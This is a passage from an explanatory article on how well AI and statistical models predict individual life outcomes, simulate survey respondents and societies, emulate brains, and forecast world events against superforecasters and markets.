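Six outcomes are also a small sample. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. The median gain over a model with a single predictor was 0.01.

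A few outcomes, mostly ones that change slowly or steadily, were much more predictable. R² was 0.63 for whether the child's parents were married to each other, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. Even for these outcomes, the complex models added little. A formula using only a child's sex and height ranking at age nine predicted height at 15 about as well as the winning model.

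### What the surveys missed

Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out where the errors came from. They deliberately included many whose child had done much better or worse at school than the best model predicted.

Some of the causes were events in the six years after the data ended. A girl whom the researchers call Bella had a stable childhood, but then her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella dropped out of high school. A boy they call Charles was predicted to have a grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. He attended school online, and during the term those grades covered, he had moved from the dining room, where his parents could see him, to the basement, where he played video games. His mother later stopped this, and his grades recovered.

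An AI with data up to age nine could learn only how often parents die and how much a parent's death tends to affect a child's grades, which would make its probabilities more accurate. A forecast updated every year would do better because it would include the death of Bella's father soon after it happened, but that is an easier task.

Other causes already existed by age nine, but the surveys left them out or recorded them crudely. While Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning, and her grandparents gave her an address in a better school district. Lola's grade average was 3.75, while the prediction was 3.04. Hennessey had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options, but the two fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. Hennessey's grade average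 was 1.25, while the prediction was 2.71.

AI could probably help here by collecting better data. A language model could hold long conversations with thousands of families at little cost and keep their full answers, which a survey has to reduce to four options. People would still have to be willing to talk. For example, Hennessey cried at school, and she said the staff had no idea what was wrong. The interviews also didn't produce a short list of questions that would have greatly improved the predictions, because the details that mattered differed from child to child.

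Adding details makes learning harder. If each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be $2^{12942}$ combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed only simple effects and interactions between pairs, the model would still have 500,500 numbers to estimate from data on 2,121 children. Without new data, a more intelligent system could help most by reducing this learning error, since it could use knowledge from elsewhere. For example, it might already have learned that a reliable neighbour can keep a child in school, so it would not have to infer this from a handful of cases.

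The interviews can't show how much of the error each cause accounts for, because forty families are too few and people can usually find a reason afterward for how their lives turned out. The main interviewer didn't know the child's grades or the prediction, which guards against leading questions but not against the family's hindsight.

### Records of whole populations

Government registers cover far more people than surveys do. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network called life2vec on Danish records of jobs, income, addresses and medical diagnoses. Like Delphi-2M, the network represents a life as text, with each event as a short sentence. It used records from 2008 to 2015 to predict whether people aged 35 to 65 would survive the next four years.

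Life2vec scored 0.41 on a correlation measure where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, 11% better than methods such as life tables and simpler neural networks. The researchers concluded that accurate predictions about individuals are possible. Communications of the ACM gives the model's accuracy as 78.8%, but that figure comes from a test group in which half the people had died, whereas more than 95% of this age group survive four years. Suppose 40 people in 1,000 die, and the model correctly classifies 78.8% of those who die and 78.8% of those who live. It would flag about 32 of the 40 deaths and also 204 survivors, so only 13% of the people it flagged would die.

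Death within four years is also a different kind of outcome from a teenager's grades, because serious illnesses often appear in the records before a death. When Savcisens and colleagues used life2vec to predict answers to four personality questions, it scored higher than a simpler network on all four, but the difference was statistically significant on only two.

A competition in the Netherlands gives a better idea of what more data can do, because it used both a survey and a national register to predict the same outcome. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*. In 2024, 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child from 2021 to 2023. The training data included known outcomes for 987 people in the survey and about four million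 in the register.

The organisers used the F1 score, which combines the share of actual parents a model identifies with the share of its positive predictions that are right. A perfect score is 1. The best register model identified 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of its positive predictions were right, so its F1 score was 0.59.

| | Survey | Register |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model using age, education, partner and existing children | 0.25 | 0.19 |
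| Simple model using only people's stated plans to have children | 0.64 | Not recorded |
| Best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

Part of the survey's lead arises because 22% of its participants had a child, compared with 15% in the register, and a higher rate makes a high F1 score easier to reach. After the organisers matched the two rates, the best survey model scored 0.63, still no worse than the register model. When they tested both models on the same people, the survey model had the smaller squared error.

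Training on more people raised accuracy only a little. When Sivak and colleagues trained the best register model on a sample as small as the survey's, it scored 0.50. Using about 4,000 times as many people raised the score to 0.59, and nearly all of the gain came from the first 100,000 people. New kinds of information helped more. The survey models did much worse without people's stated plans, and nothing else in the survey made up for the loss. Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68 for people covered by both.

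The estimated ceiling comes from a simulation of chance in reproduction. Two couples who start trying for a child on the same day may conceive years apart, some pregnancies end in miscarriage, and contraception sometimes fails. Even a forecaster who knew everyone's plans would make mistakes. Better biological measurements might predict some of this, which would raise the ceiling. But the simulation also assumes that nobody changes their mind and that couples who want a child start trying at once and keep trying, so the real ceiling is probably lower and the headroom smaller than the table suggests.

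More advanced models didn't close the gap. The winners in both parts of the competition used ensembles of decision trees, a standard method. A version of life2vec and a language model, both adapted to the Dutch registers, each scored 0.57. *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes* (Satish, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained on written summaries of the lives of six million Dutch people. The model predicted births better than a simple demographic model did, and it improved when the summaries included a prediction from decision trees.

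Language models may have more to offer when there are few cases to learn from. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) adapted a language model with 24 billion parameters to long-running surveys, so that it could draw on what it had already learned from text. They found it three times as good as the best alternative at predicting both what would happen next and when. That is a large relative gain, but accuracy could still be low, since going from 5% right to 15% right would also be a threefold improvement. Today's language models are much stronger than those available for the Dutch competition and may reduce learning error further, but they still can't tell from a tax record that a couple has decided to try for a baby.

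### Judges, caseworkers and algorithms

These studies compared models with one another, not with teachers or social workers who knew the people involved. Professionals face the same unpredictable events and often use what they know inconsistently, so an algorithm can predict better than they do and still be wrong frequently.

American judges deciding bail, for example, have to predict whether a defendant will return to court if released. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that replacing judges with a machine-learning model could cut the number of people held before trial by 40% and reduce racial disparities, without increasing crime. The estimate doesn't come from an experiment. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers inferred it from similar defendants whom other judges released.

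Predictions in criminal justice are not very accurate in absolute terms. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to assess whether defendants will offend again. It was right about 65% of the time. A formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions was about as accurate, as were small groups of online volunteers with no legal training.

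The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are prominent critics of using such predictions to make decisions about people. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), they, Angelina Wang and Solon Barocas argue that low accuracy is only one of several problems, and that redesigning the software won't easily fix them. The data often measure the wrong thing, such as arrests instead of crimes. People may have no practical way to challenge a score. Even a correct prediction can lead to a bad decision. One model correctly predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die, but this was because hospitals gave them more intensive care. Using the model to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger.

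A common argument for using weak predictions is that somebody has to decide anyway, and a modest improvement on a poor human prediction can still do a lot of good. Suppose 60 of a city's 1,000 poorest families will be evicted this year, and the city can afford to help 100. If it chose at random, it would reach about six of the 60. Suppose instead that a model picks out 100 families with a 22% chance of eviction, leaving 900 whose average chance is 4.2%. The model's R² would be only about 0.05, similar to that of the best Challenge entry for eviction, but the city would reach about 22 of the 60 families.

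The same model would be much harder to defend if landlords used it to reject tenants, since 78 of the 100 families they turned away would have kept up their tenancies. How accurate a model needs to be therefore depends on what happens to the people it gets wrong. The reply also supports prediction in general more than advanced AI, because a formula with four predictors may do nearly as well. Salganik and colleagues advise governments to compare any complex model with such a formula and with their own experts before paying for it.

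Lundberg and colleagues recommend judging a prediction by whether it leads to better outcomes, which usually requires an experiment. In a child protection experiment, Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills gave caseworkers risk scores for randomly selected reports of possible abuse or neglect. Fewer children later went to hospital with injuries when caseworkers had the score, although caseworkers could ignore it.

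## Can AI simulate how people and societies behave?

Predicting how a person would answer a question today should be easier than predicting what will happen to them. Researchers and companies now use language models to simulate people answering surveys, taking part in experiments or talking to each other, and hope that real people would respond the same way.

How hard it is to simulate people depends on what is being predicted. Language models already predict some average responses about as well as experts do. A charity would need this kind of prediction to judge which of two appeals will raise more money on average. The models are much weaker at telling individuals apart, which a shop would need to do to predict what one particular customer will buy. There is very little evidence that they can predict the course of a society, such as how a whole country would change over five years under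 a new tax, while people copy and persuade one another.

### How a language model stands in for a person

The cheapest way to simulate people with a language model is to describe a person in the prompt. A researcher might tell the model to answer a question as a 45-year-old nurse in Ohio who votes Republican, then repeat the question with thousands of other profiles that together match the population. To simulate an experiment, the researcher adds one message to the prompts for half of the profiles and a different message to the rest, then compares the average answers.

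A digital twin simulates a real person by prompting a model with that person's answers to earlier surveys, or the transcript of a long interview. The model then infers what someone with that history would say. Researchers can also fine-tune a model, or train it further, on records of what people said or chose in past studies. This can reduce some general faults, such as simulated people differing from one another less than real people do.

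### Average responses

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. The final version, *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and about 119,000 participants, and finds that GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. GPT-4 doesn't seem to have done this by memorizing published results, because the correlation stayed high for studies that weren't yet public when its training data ended. The researchers also tried predicting the results of 15 "megastudies", large experiments that each test many interventions. Correlations were lower for these, both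 for the model and for pooled expert forecasts.

But correlation ignores the size of the effects. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Suppose three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the errors are 1, 2 and 3 points, as large as if the model had predicted no effect for any message. Halving every prediction would fix this, as long as the model exaggerates new effects by the same factor. A researcher who didn't correct the predictions would recruit too few people for a study, because detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many participants.

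GPT-4 is an old model, and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was far worse at predicting study results. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared both models with 119 experts at predicting the results of one large study of emotions and gender. The correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.07 for GPT-3.5, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the experts. Forecasts can probably still improve somewhat, since Bickley reports that combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones worked better than using either alone.

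Newer work has moved beyond surveys. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) had language models forecast 3,068 results from 39 economics papers, using the plans researchers had registered in advance. The forecasts were much more accurate than predicting zero or the average effect in other papers. The models' stated uncertainty was also about right, and they gave wider ranges for effects that were harder to predict.

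Models do worse when the answer depends on a combination of circumstances. *The AI interviewer* cites a project that repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes another project, in which GPT-4 chose the right outcome for about 78% of published field experiments but was less accurate on studies of gender and on those outside Western countries.

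Differences between groups are hard to predict for similar reasons. The model in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) got the direction of group differences right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. Its advantage looks smaller when measured by the share of simulated respondents who would have to switch answers to match the real survey. On questions the model hadn't seen, from familiar surveys, that share was 4.5%, compared with 5.6% if every group were given the national result.

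### Predicting one person's answers

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of simulated individuals. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on current issues. The researchers then put each transcript into a language model's prompt and had the model answer 177 questions as that participant would. The questions came from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. The participants answered the same questions themselves twice, two weeks apart.

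The simulations matched people's first answers 69% of the time, and people matched their own first answers 81% of the time. Many accounts divide the first figure by the second and quote the result, 85%, as the accuracy of the simulations. Dividing is sound because we can't expect a model to match people's answers perfectly if people change them within two weeks.

But the result is less impressive than it sounds, because a method that uses no information about the individuals can also score highly. Park and colleagues have since repeated the test with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and the table expresses those results in two additional ways. The last column shows the model's improvement over giving everyone the most common answer, as a share of the improvement needed to match people's own consistency.

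| Method | Matches the person's answer | Divided by own consistency | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Interview and surveys, fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

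The interview closed half of the gap, which is a real achievement but a much smaller one than readers might infer from "87%". A demographic profile helped very little.

People's own consistency isn't the true ceiling either. If someone answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time, two of their answers will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always predicts "yes" will be right 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy will be 118% (80/68). A model could therefore score 100% on this measure and still have room to improve.

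Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got much weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built digital twins of people who had answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences, then gave the people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain article. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was 0.20. At that level, comparing the twins of two random people would correctly show which person gave the higher answer only about 56% of the time.

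Accuracy hardly depended on the personal data. The researchers scored each answer by its distance from the real one, so an answer that was one point off on a scale from 1 to 7 scored 0.83. Twins averaged 0.748, simulations that used only demographics 0.746, and a model with no information about the person 0.734. Even random answers scored 0.629. The twins' average answers were also off by about as much as you would expect from a survey of ten real people.

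The two projects differ partly because they calculate correlations differently. Park and colleagues took one person at a time and compared answers across questions. Because almost everyone agrees with certain statements and rejects certain others, a model can do well on this measure even if it captures little about the individual. Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and compared answers across people, which shows whether the twins capture differences between them.

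The questions also differed. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews directly answered about 10% of the survey questions and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about another 40%. Peng and colleagues deliberately included new situations, which also made it less likely that the model had read about the experiment. Their twins showed a strong "default effect" (a preference for whichever option is already selected) in a famous experiment but not in a newly designed one. Better models may not be enough to fix this, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall than the older GPT-4.1.

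Choices with consequences seem harder to predict than opinions. Park and colleagues had their participants play five games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' average error was between 0.27 and 0.29. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, so the interviews and surveys didn't help. When participants played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. The values people describe in interviews may be a poor guide to what they do with money.

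### A model of human choice

To build Centaur, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama, an open language model, on more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments, each written out as text. For example, a person might choose repeatedly between two slot machines, seeing the winnings each time, and the model had to predict the next choice. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than the original Llama did, and nearly always better than models psychologists had designed for that task. It also did well on some experiments that differed from those in its training data.

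The researchers presented Centaur in *Nature* in 2025 as a step towards a unified theory of the mind, and this claim drew most of the criticism. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought, and would probably fit any data with regular patterns, even if no human produced the data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that two systems can give the same answers through entirely different processes.

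These objections matter less for forecasting than for psychology, because a predictive tool doesn't need to think as people do. But they become important when a model faces situations unlike its training data, because a model that has learned only surface patterns may then stop behaving like a person. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, while people usually manage about seven. Peng and colleagues also got worse results building digital twins with Centaur than with GPT, though they think this may be partly because Centaur is built on an older Llama model.

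### Simulated societies

Researchers were simulating societies long before language models existed. In an agent-based model, simulated people, called agents, follow simple rules and interact with one another, and a program records what happens to the group. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling placed two groups of agents on a grid and had them move if too few of their neighbours belonged to their own group. Even when the rule let agents stay where they were a local minority, the two groups ended up largely separate. The model showed how mild preferences could produce strong segregation, but it did not forecast segregation in any particular city.

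Language models can replace the simple rules with behavior closer to conversation and planning. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes a small simulated town whose inhabitants remembered events, formed relationships and passed on news. One hundred people judged how believable the inhabitants' answers were, which is a good test for a computer game but doesn't show whether a real town would behave the same way.

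Companies now sell such simulations as forecasts. 虎嗅网's *AI开始预测人类* (2026), a Chinese business article, reports that investors value the start-up Simile at $2 billion and its rival Aaru at nearly $1 billion. The research project MatrAIx has created 8.3 billion simulated people, about one for everyone alive.

Simulating more people averages out only the errors that differ between them. By the same formula that applied to overlapping medical clues, if the errors of any two simulated people have a correlation of 0.01, 8.3 billion of them reduce error no more than 100 independent ones would. People simulated by the same language model probably share more error than that. In Park and colleagues' data, for example, real people's attitudes had an average correlation of 0.26 with their political ideology. The correlation was 0.57 for simulations based on demographic profiles, and using interviews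 and surveys reduced it only to 0.38. An electorate simulated this way would be too neatly divided into left and right.

Interaction can then magnify these errors. Suppose that a people's support for a policy is a base level a, plus 0.8 points for every point of support they see around them. The average support x must satisfy

$$x = a + 0.8x, \qquad x = \frac{a}{1-0.8} = 5a$$

If the simulation gets the base level wrong by two percentage points, its forecast will be wrong by ten.

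Sudden changes are even more sensitive to small errors about individuals. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a crowd of 100 people in which one person will riot unprompted, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to 99. Each person sets off the next, and all 100 riot. If the person who needed one other rioter needs two instead, only the first person riots. A simulation that was right about 99 of these people and slightly wrong about the other could therefore predict a riot of 100 people when only one would riot.

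Even a perfect simulation might show only a range of possible outcomes. In an experiment published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let about 14,000 people listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. They assigned some participants at random to eight separate "worlds", where each participant could see how often others in the same world had downloaded each song. One song came first in one world and 40th in another. Every world had the same songs and the same kind of listener, so nobody could have predicted the song's rank from those alone.

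Few real forecasts are available to judge these simulations by. Aaru simulated voters before the 2024 American presidential election and got the result wrong, though one miss in a close election proves little. The company also closely reproduced a survey by the consulting firm EY in a single day, but this proves little too, because the survey's results already existed. 虎嗅网 notes that the industry still has no common standard for checking its predictions. A convincing test would need a long series of published forecasts, scored against polls and simple baselines.

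Results are better for narrower questions. *AI可测试性格，并预测人类反应* (冯, 2026) reports that GPT-4 accurately predicted the average answers to two new personality questionnaires before 600 people filled them in. In May 2020, Anton Pichler, J. Doyne Farmer and colleagues forecast the British economy under lockdown using a model whose agents were industries instead of people. They predicted that output in the second quarter would be 21.5% lower than at the end of 2019, and the first official estimate was 22.1%. However, half of the quarter had already passed, and the lockdown rules had determined much of the outcome.

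### Simulating a particular brain

The most ambitious way to predict a person would be to copy their brain into a computer and run the copy. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), which extends the reasoning in Heninger's pinball essay to people, argues that even a copy as accurate as physics allows would match the original for only about a second. This is because some brain activity is chaotic, with a Lyapunov time of less than a second.

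The figure of "about a second" is rough, because how fast errors grow depends on which part of the brain one measures. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) cites an experiment on connected neurons from guinea pigs in which errors doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. In recordings of whole human brains during epileptic seizures, they doubled every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. An error of one part in a billion needs 30 doublings to reach full size, which would take less than a third of a second in the guinea pig neurons and 9 to 15 seconds in the human brains. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would add only ten doublings, and the random motion of molecules constantly creates new errors. Exact emulation for even an hour therefore looks impossible wherever the brain is chaotic.

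Researchers don't know how much of a healthy brain is chaotic, and they disagree about whether ordinary brain recordings show chaos or just noise. Either would prevent exact prediction. Some brain circuits switch between chaotic and regular behaviour. For example, the neurons that process smell in a rabbit normally fire chaotically, but they settle into a repeating pattern when the rabbit smells something it has learned to recognise.

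People are still often predictable. Most of us can say where a colleague will be at ten o'clock on Monday. Park and colleagues' participants gave the same answers about 80% of the time after two weeks. Even if chaos makes the firing of individual neurons unpredictable, a person's memories, habits and opinions can remain predictable because the brain stores them in fairly stable connections.

AI Impacts accepts this. It suggests that some parts of the brain aren't chaotic, and that others may have stable statistics even though their exact activity is unpredictable. A simulation could then give probabilities for what someone will do. These probabilities would be least useful when a person is almost evenly torn between two options, such as two jobs, because a tiny difference could decide the choice and change the statistics of everything that follows.

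AI Impacts also doubts that a detailed simulation would predict people better than good rules of thumb, just as historical averages beat a detailed weather forecast at long range. That comparison holds for a single run, but an ensemble of runs from a good weather model eventually spreads out to match the historical averages. An ensemble of accurate brain simulations should likewise do no worse than rules of thumb. The difficulty is making the simulations accurate enough, which depends on whether the details below some level, such as whole neurons, average out.

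One way to find out is to simulate small animals. Biologists have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but AI Impacts noted in 2023 that nobody had made a simulation that behaved like the worm. A Chinese team made progress in 2024 with BAAIWorm, which connects simulated neurons to a simulated body that wriggles towards food much as a real worm does. The same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the brain of an adult fruit fly from a new map of its roughly 140,000 neurons. Their model correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and which make the fly start to feed.

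Shiu and colleagues used the same simple formula for every neuron and ignored its internal chemistry, so at least some behaviour can be predicted with a much simplified model of the brain. But feeding is a reflex that all healthy flies share. Predicting what one particular fly will do next would also require its current brain activity and the strengths of its connections, and a wiring map made from a dead brain shows neither directly. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons, and much of the difference between one person and another probably lies in those missing details.

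## Can AI forecast world events better than the best human forecasters?

AI forecasting systems now predict elections, wars and economic figures about as well as the best human forecasters, at least on questions that resolve within a few months. No large test has shown them to be clearly better. But they are far cheaper and faster, so they can answer many questions that nobody would pay a team of people to study.

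### Experts and superforecasters

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed deeply about how the Cold War was going. He began collecting political and economic predictions from experts and waited to see which came true. The experts did barely better than random guessing, according to results published in 2005 (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*).

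Tetlock then looked for people who could do better, and found a small group now called superforecasters. Their skill comes less from specialist knowledge than from careful habits of judgement. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) note in *AIA Forecaster* that even specialists are often poor forecasters in their own field. Predicting a country's next election better than an expert on its politics is therefore an easy test for an AI. A harder test is to beat superforecasters, or the professionals whom the forecasting website Metaculus picks from its top users.

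### How an AI forecasting system works

Most AI forecasting systems have one or more general language models follow a fixed procedure. Suppose the question is whether a coalition government will fall before spring. The system from the company Cassi AI first breaks this into smaller questions, such as how many seats the coalition holds and how often similar coalitions have collapsed. It then searches for recent articles and discards irrelevant or outdated ones.

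Alur and colleagues, at the investment firm Bridgewater, let the model choose each search based on what the last one found. After reading an article that mentions a difficult budget, for example, the model might search for the date of the budget vote. In a test on live questions, the system's Brier score was 3.6 times worse without search.

Several copies of the model research the question separately, and each gives a probability. Single forecasts are unstable because one copy may miss an important article and another may rely on a misleading historical average. Averaging them removes much of this noise. Another model that read all the forecasts and chose a final answer did worse than the plain average because it gave too much weight to unusual opinions. A supervisor model now does better by looking for points on which the copies disagree, such as whether a coalition has 74 seats or 76, and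 running further searches to settle them.

The last step is a statistical correction. Language models tend to hedge, giving perhaps 60% to an event whose true chance is 85%. By the formula for the expected Brier score, that costs 0.25², or 0.0625. The usual remedy, Platt scaling, works on the odds:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

Here p is the model's forecast and p′ is the corrected one. Developers choose a and b to fit past questions. If a is 2 and b is 0, the formula squares the odds, so 60% becomes 69%, 80% becomes 94%, and 50% stays the same. A Metaculus review, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), found that this kind of correction improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 on average.

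The review estimates that a good procedure improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Metaculus runs its own simple bots, which get a news summary and a prompt saying that the world usually changes slowly. Some of these bots reached the top ten in every earlier bot tournament that Metaculus lists, but none did in spring 2026. Small mistakes can still badly hurt a bot's score. One developer's bot lost 80 points on a single question by confusing units, and other bots have mistaken open questions for settled ones and answered with near certainty.

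Bridgewater's system had a Brier score of 0.108 on questions that had already resolved, compared with 0.111 for the median superforecaster forecast. But testing on past questions risks data leakage, because a search can turn up an article written after the event. The researchers found such leaks in 1.65% of search results. Contests about events that haven't happened yet are therefore better evidence. The researchers also tried the system on 64 live market questions, too few to show whether it was better or worse than the market.

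### ForecastBench

ForecastBench is an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices or counts of armed clashes. The other half are "market questions", taken from forecasting websites and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. One market question was whether Ukraine would hold a presidential election before a ceasefire with Russia.

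The institute adjusts each forecaster's Brier score for the difficulty of the questions and converts it to an index:

$$\text{index} = 100\,(1-\sqrt{\text{adjusted Brier score}})$$

In autumn 2026, Harford reported that the best specialised AI systems scored 68.8 on an index of forecasting accuracy, almost matching the typical superforecaster's 68.9. That gap is only about 0.0006 in Brier score. Ordinary people scored 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored just over 61. Always answering 50% scores about 50 on this index, and perfect foresight scores 100.

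The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before. The institute considers market questions the better test of judgement because dataset questions reward looking up figures, a task that suits machines. It also cautioned that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

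Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the announcement. Its *Not So Fast* argues that many market questions are effectively dataset questions. One was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can largely answer from temperature data.

### Copying the market

A more serious objection is that AI systems may just be copying market prices. ForecastBench's market questions come with the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Good Judgment points out that forecasts by one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices.

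Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined 423,396 forecasts to see how much information the forecasters had added to the market price. Copying the price would have earned an index of 70.9 on market questions in August 2026. ForecastBench's own simple models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, so they relied heavily on the price but would have done better to copy it exactly. About three-quarters of the systems on the leaderboard did no better than copying the price would have.

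Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 entries were significantly worse than the market and that none was clearly better. The test was hard because it compared entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due, ten days newer than the price in the question. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the newer price. Among the roughly 90 entries that might have matched the market, luck alone would make about two look significantly better. But the institute and Good Judgment had singled out both entries weeks earlier, rather than picking them from the list afterward. Tested on their own, both beat the market by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters).

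On market questions, Cassi, the best AI system, scored 76.6 on the index and the superforecasters scored 75.6. Copying the market price given in the question scored well below both, at 70.9, so copying can't explain why Cassi matched the superforecasters. The superforecasters saw the market price too, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. Copying does explain much of the performance of weaker systems.

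Bridgewater's results also suggest that a good system's forecasts contain information that market prices don't. On 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets, the system's forecasts were slightly less accurate than the market's. But a combination of the two was more accurate than the market alone, which would not have happened if the system had copied prices with added noise.

The Financial Times tested an AI system on American interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. The system did as well as the market but no better, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for example, they gave a cut a 100% chance, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s (%) and the AI's was for a time below 90%.

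The superforecasters were right, but this is weak evidence that they had better judgement than the market. If the market was at 92%, their Brier score was better by only 0.0064. If the Federal Reserve had not cut rates, their score would have been worse by 0.15, and they would have needed 24 successes like this one to make up the difference. The Federal Reserve normally announces eight rate decisions a year, so it would take a long time to distinguish skill from luck this way.

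### An ageing human baseline

ForecastBench's human forecasts are also old. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and AI systems have been answering newer sets since. By August 2026, only 57 of the humans' market questions had resolved. To compare the two groups, the institute must estimate how hard each set was, and it admits that this becomes less reliable over time. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, even though their forecasts hadn't changed, because the newer questions were harder and the index is rescaled for difficulty.

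Good Judgment adds that these superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and keep revising their answers, and research from Tetlock's tournaments shows that teams beat individuals. The institute promised a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Harford wrote that it was still collecting them, and in late November forecasting writers were still citing the July comparison.

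### Professionals against bots

Metaculus avoids the problem of old forecasts by giving people and bots the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, describes the spring 2026 contest, which had 173 bots and 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It picked the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so that luck on the 99 shared questions couldn't affect the selection. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

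For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

$$100 \ln\frac{\text{bots' probability for what happened}}{\text{professionals' probability for what happened}}$$

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column of the table illustrates the size of the gap by showing the probability the bots would have given the actual outcome if the professionals had given it 60%.

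| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' forecast when professionals say 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 54% |
| Autumn 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 55% |
| Early 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 50% |
| Mid-2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 59.8% |

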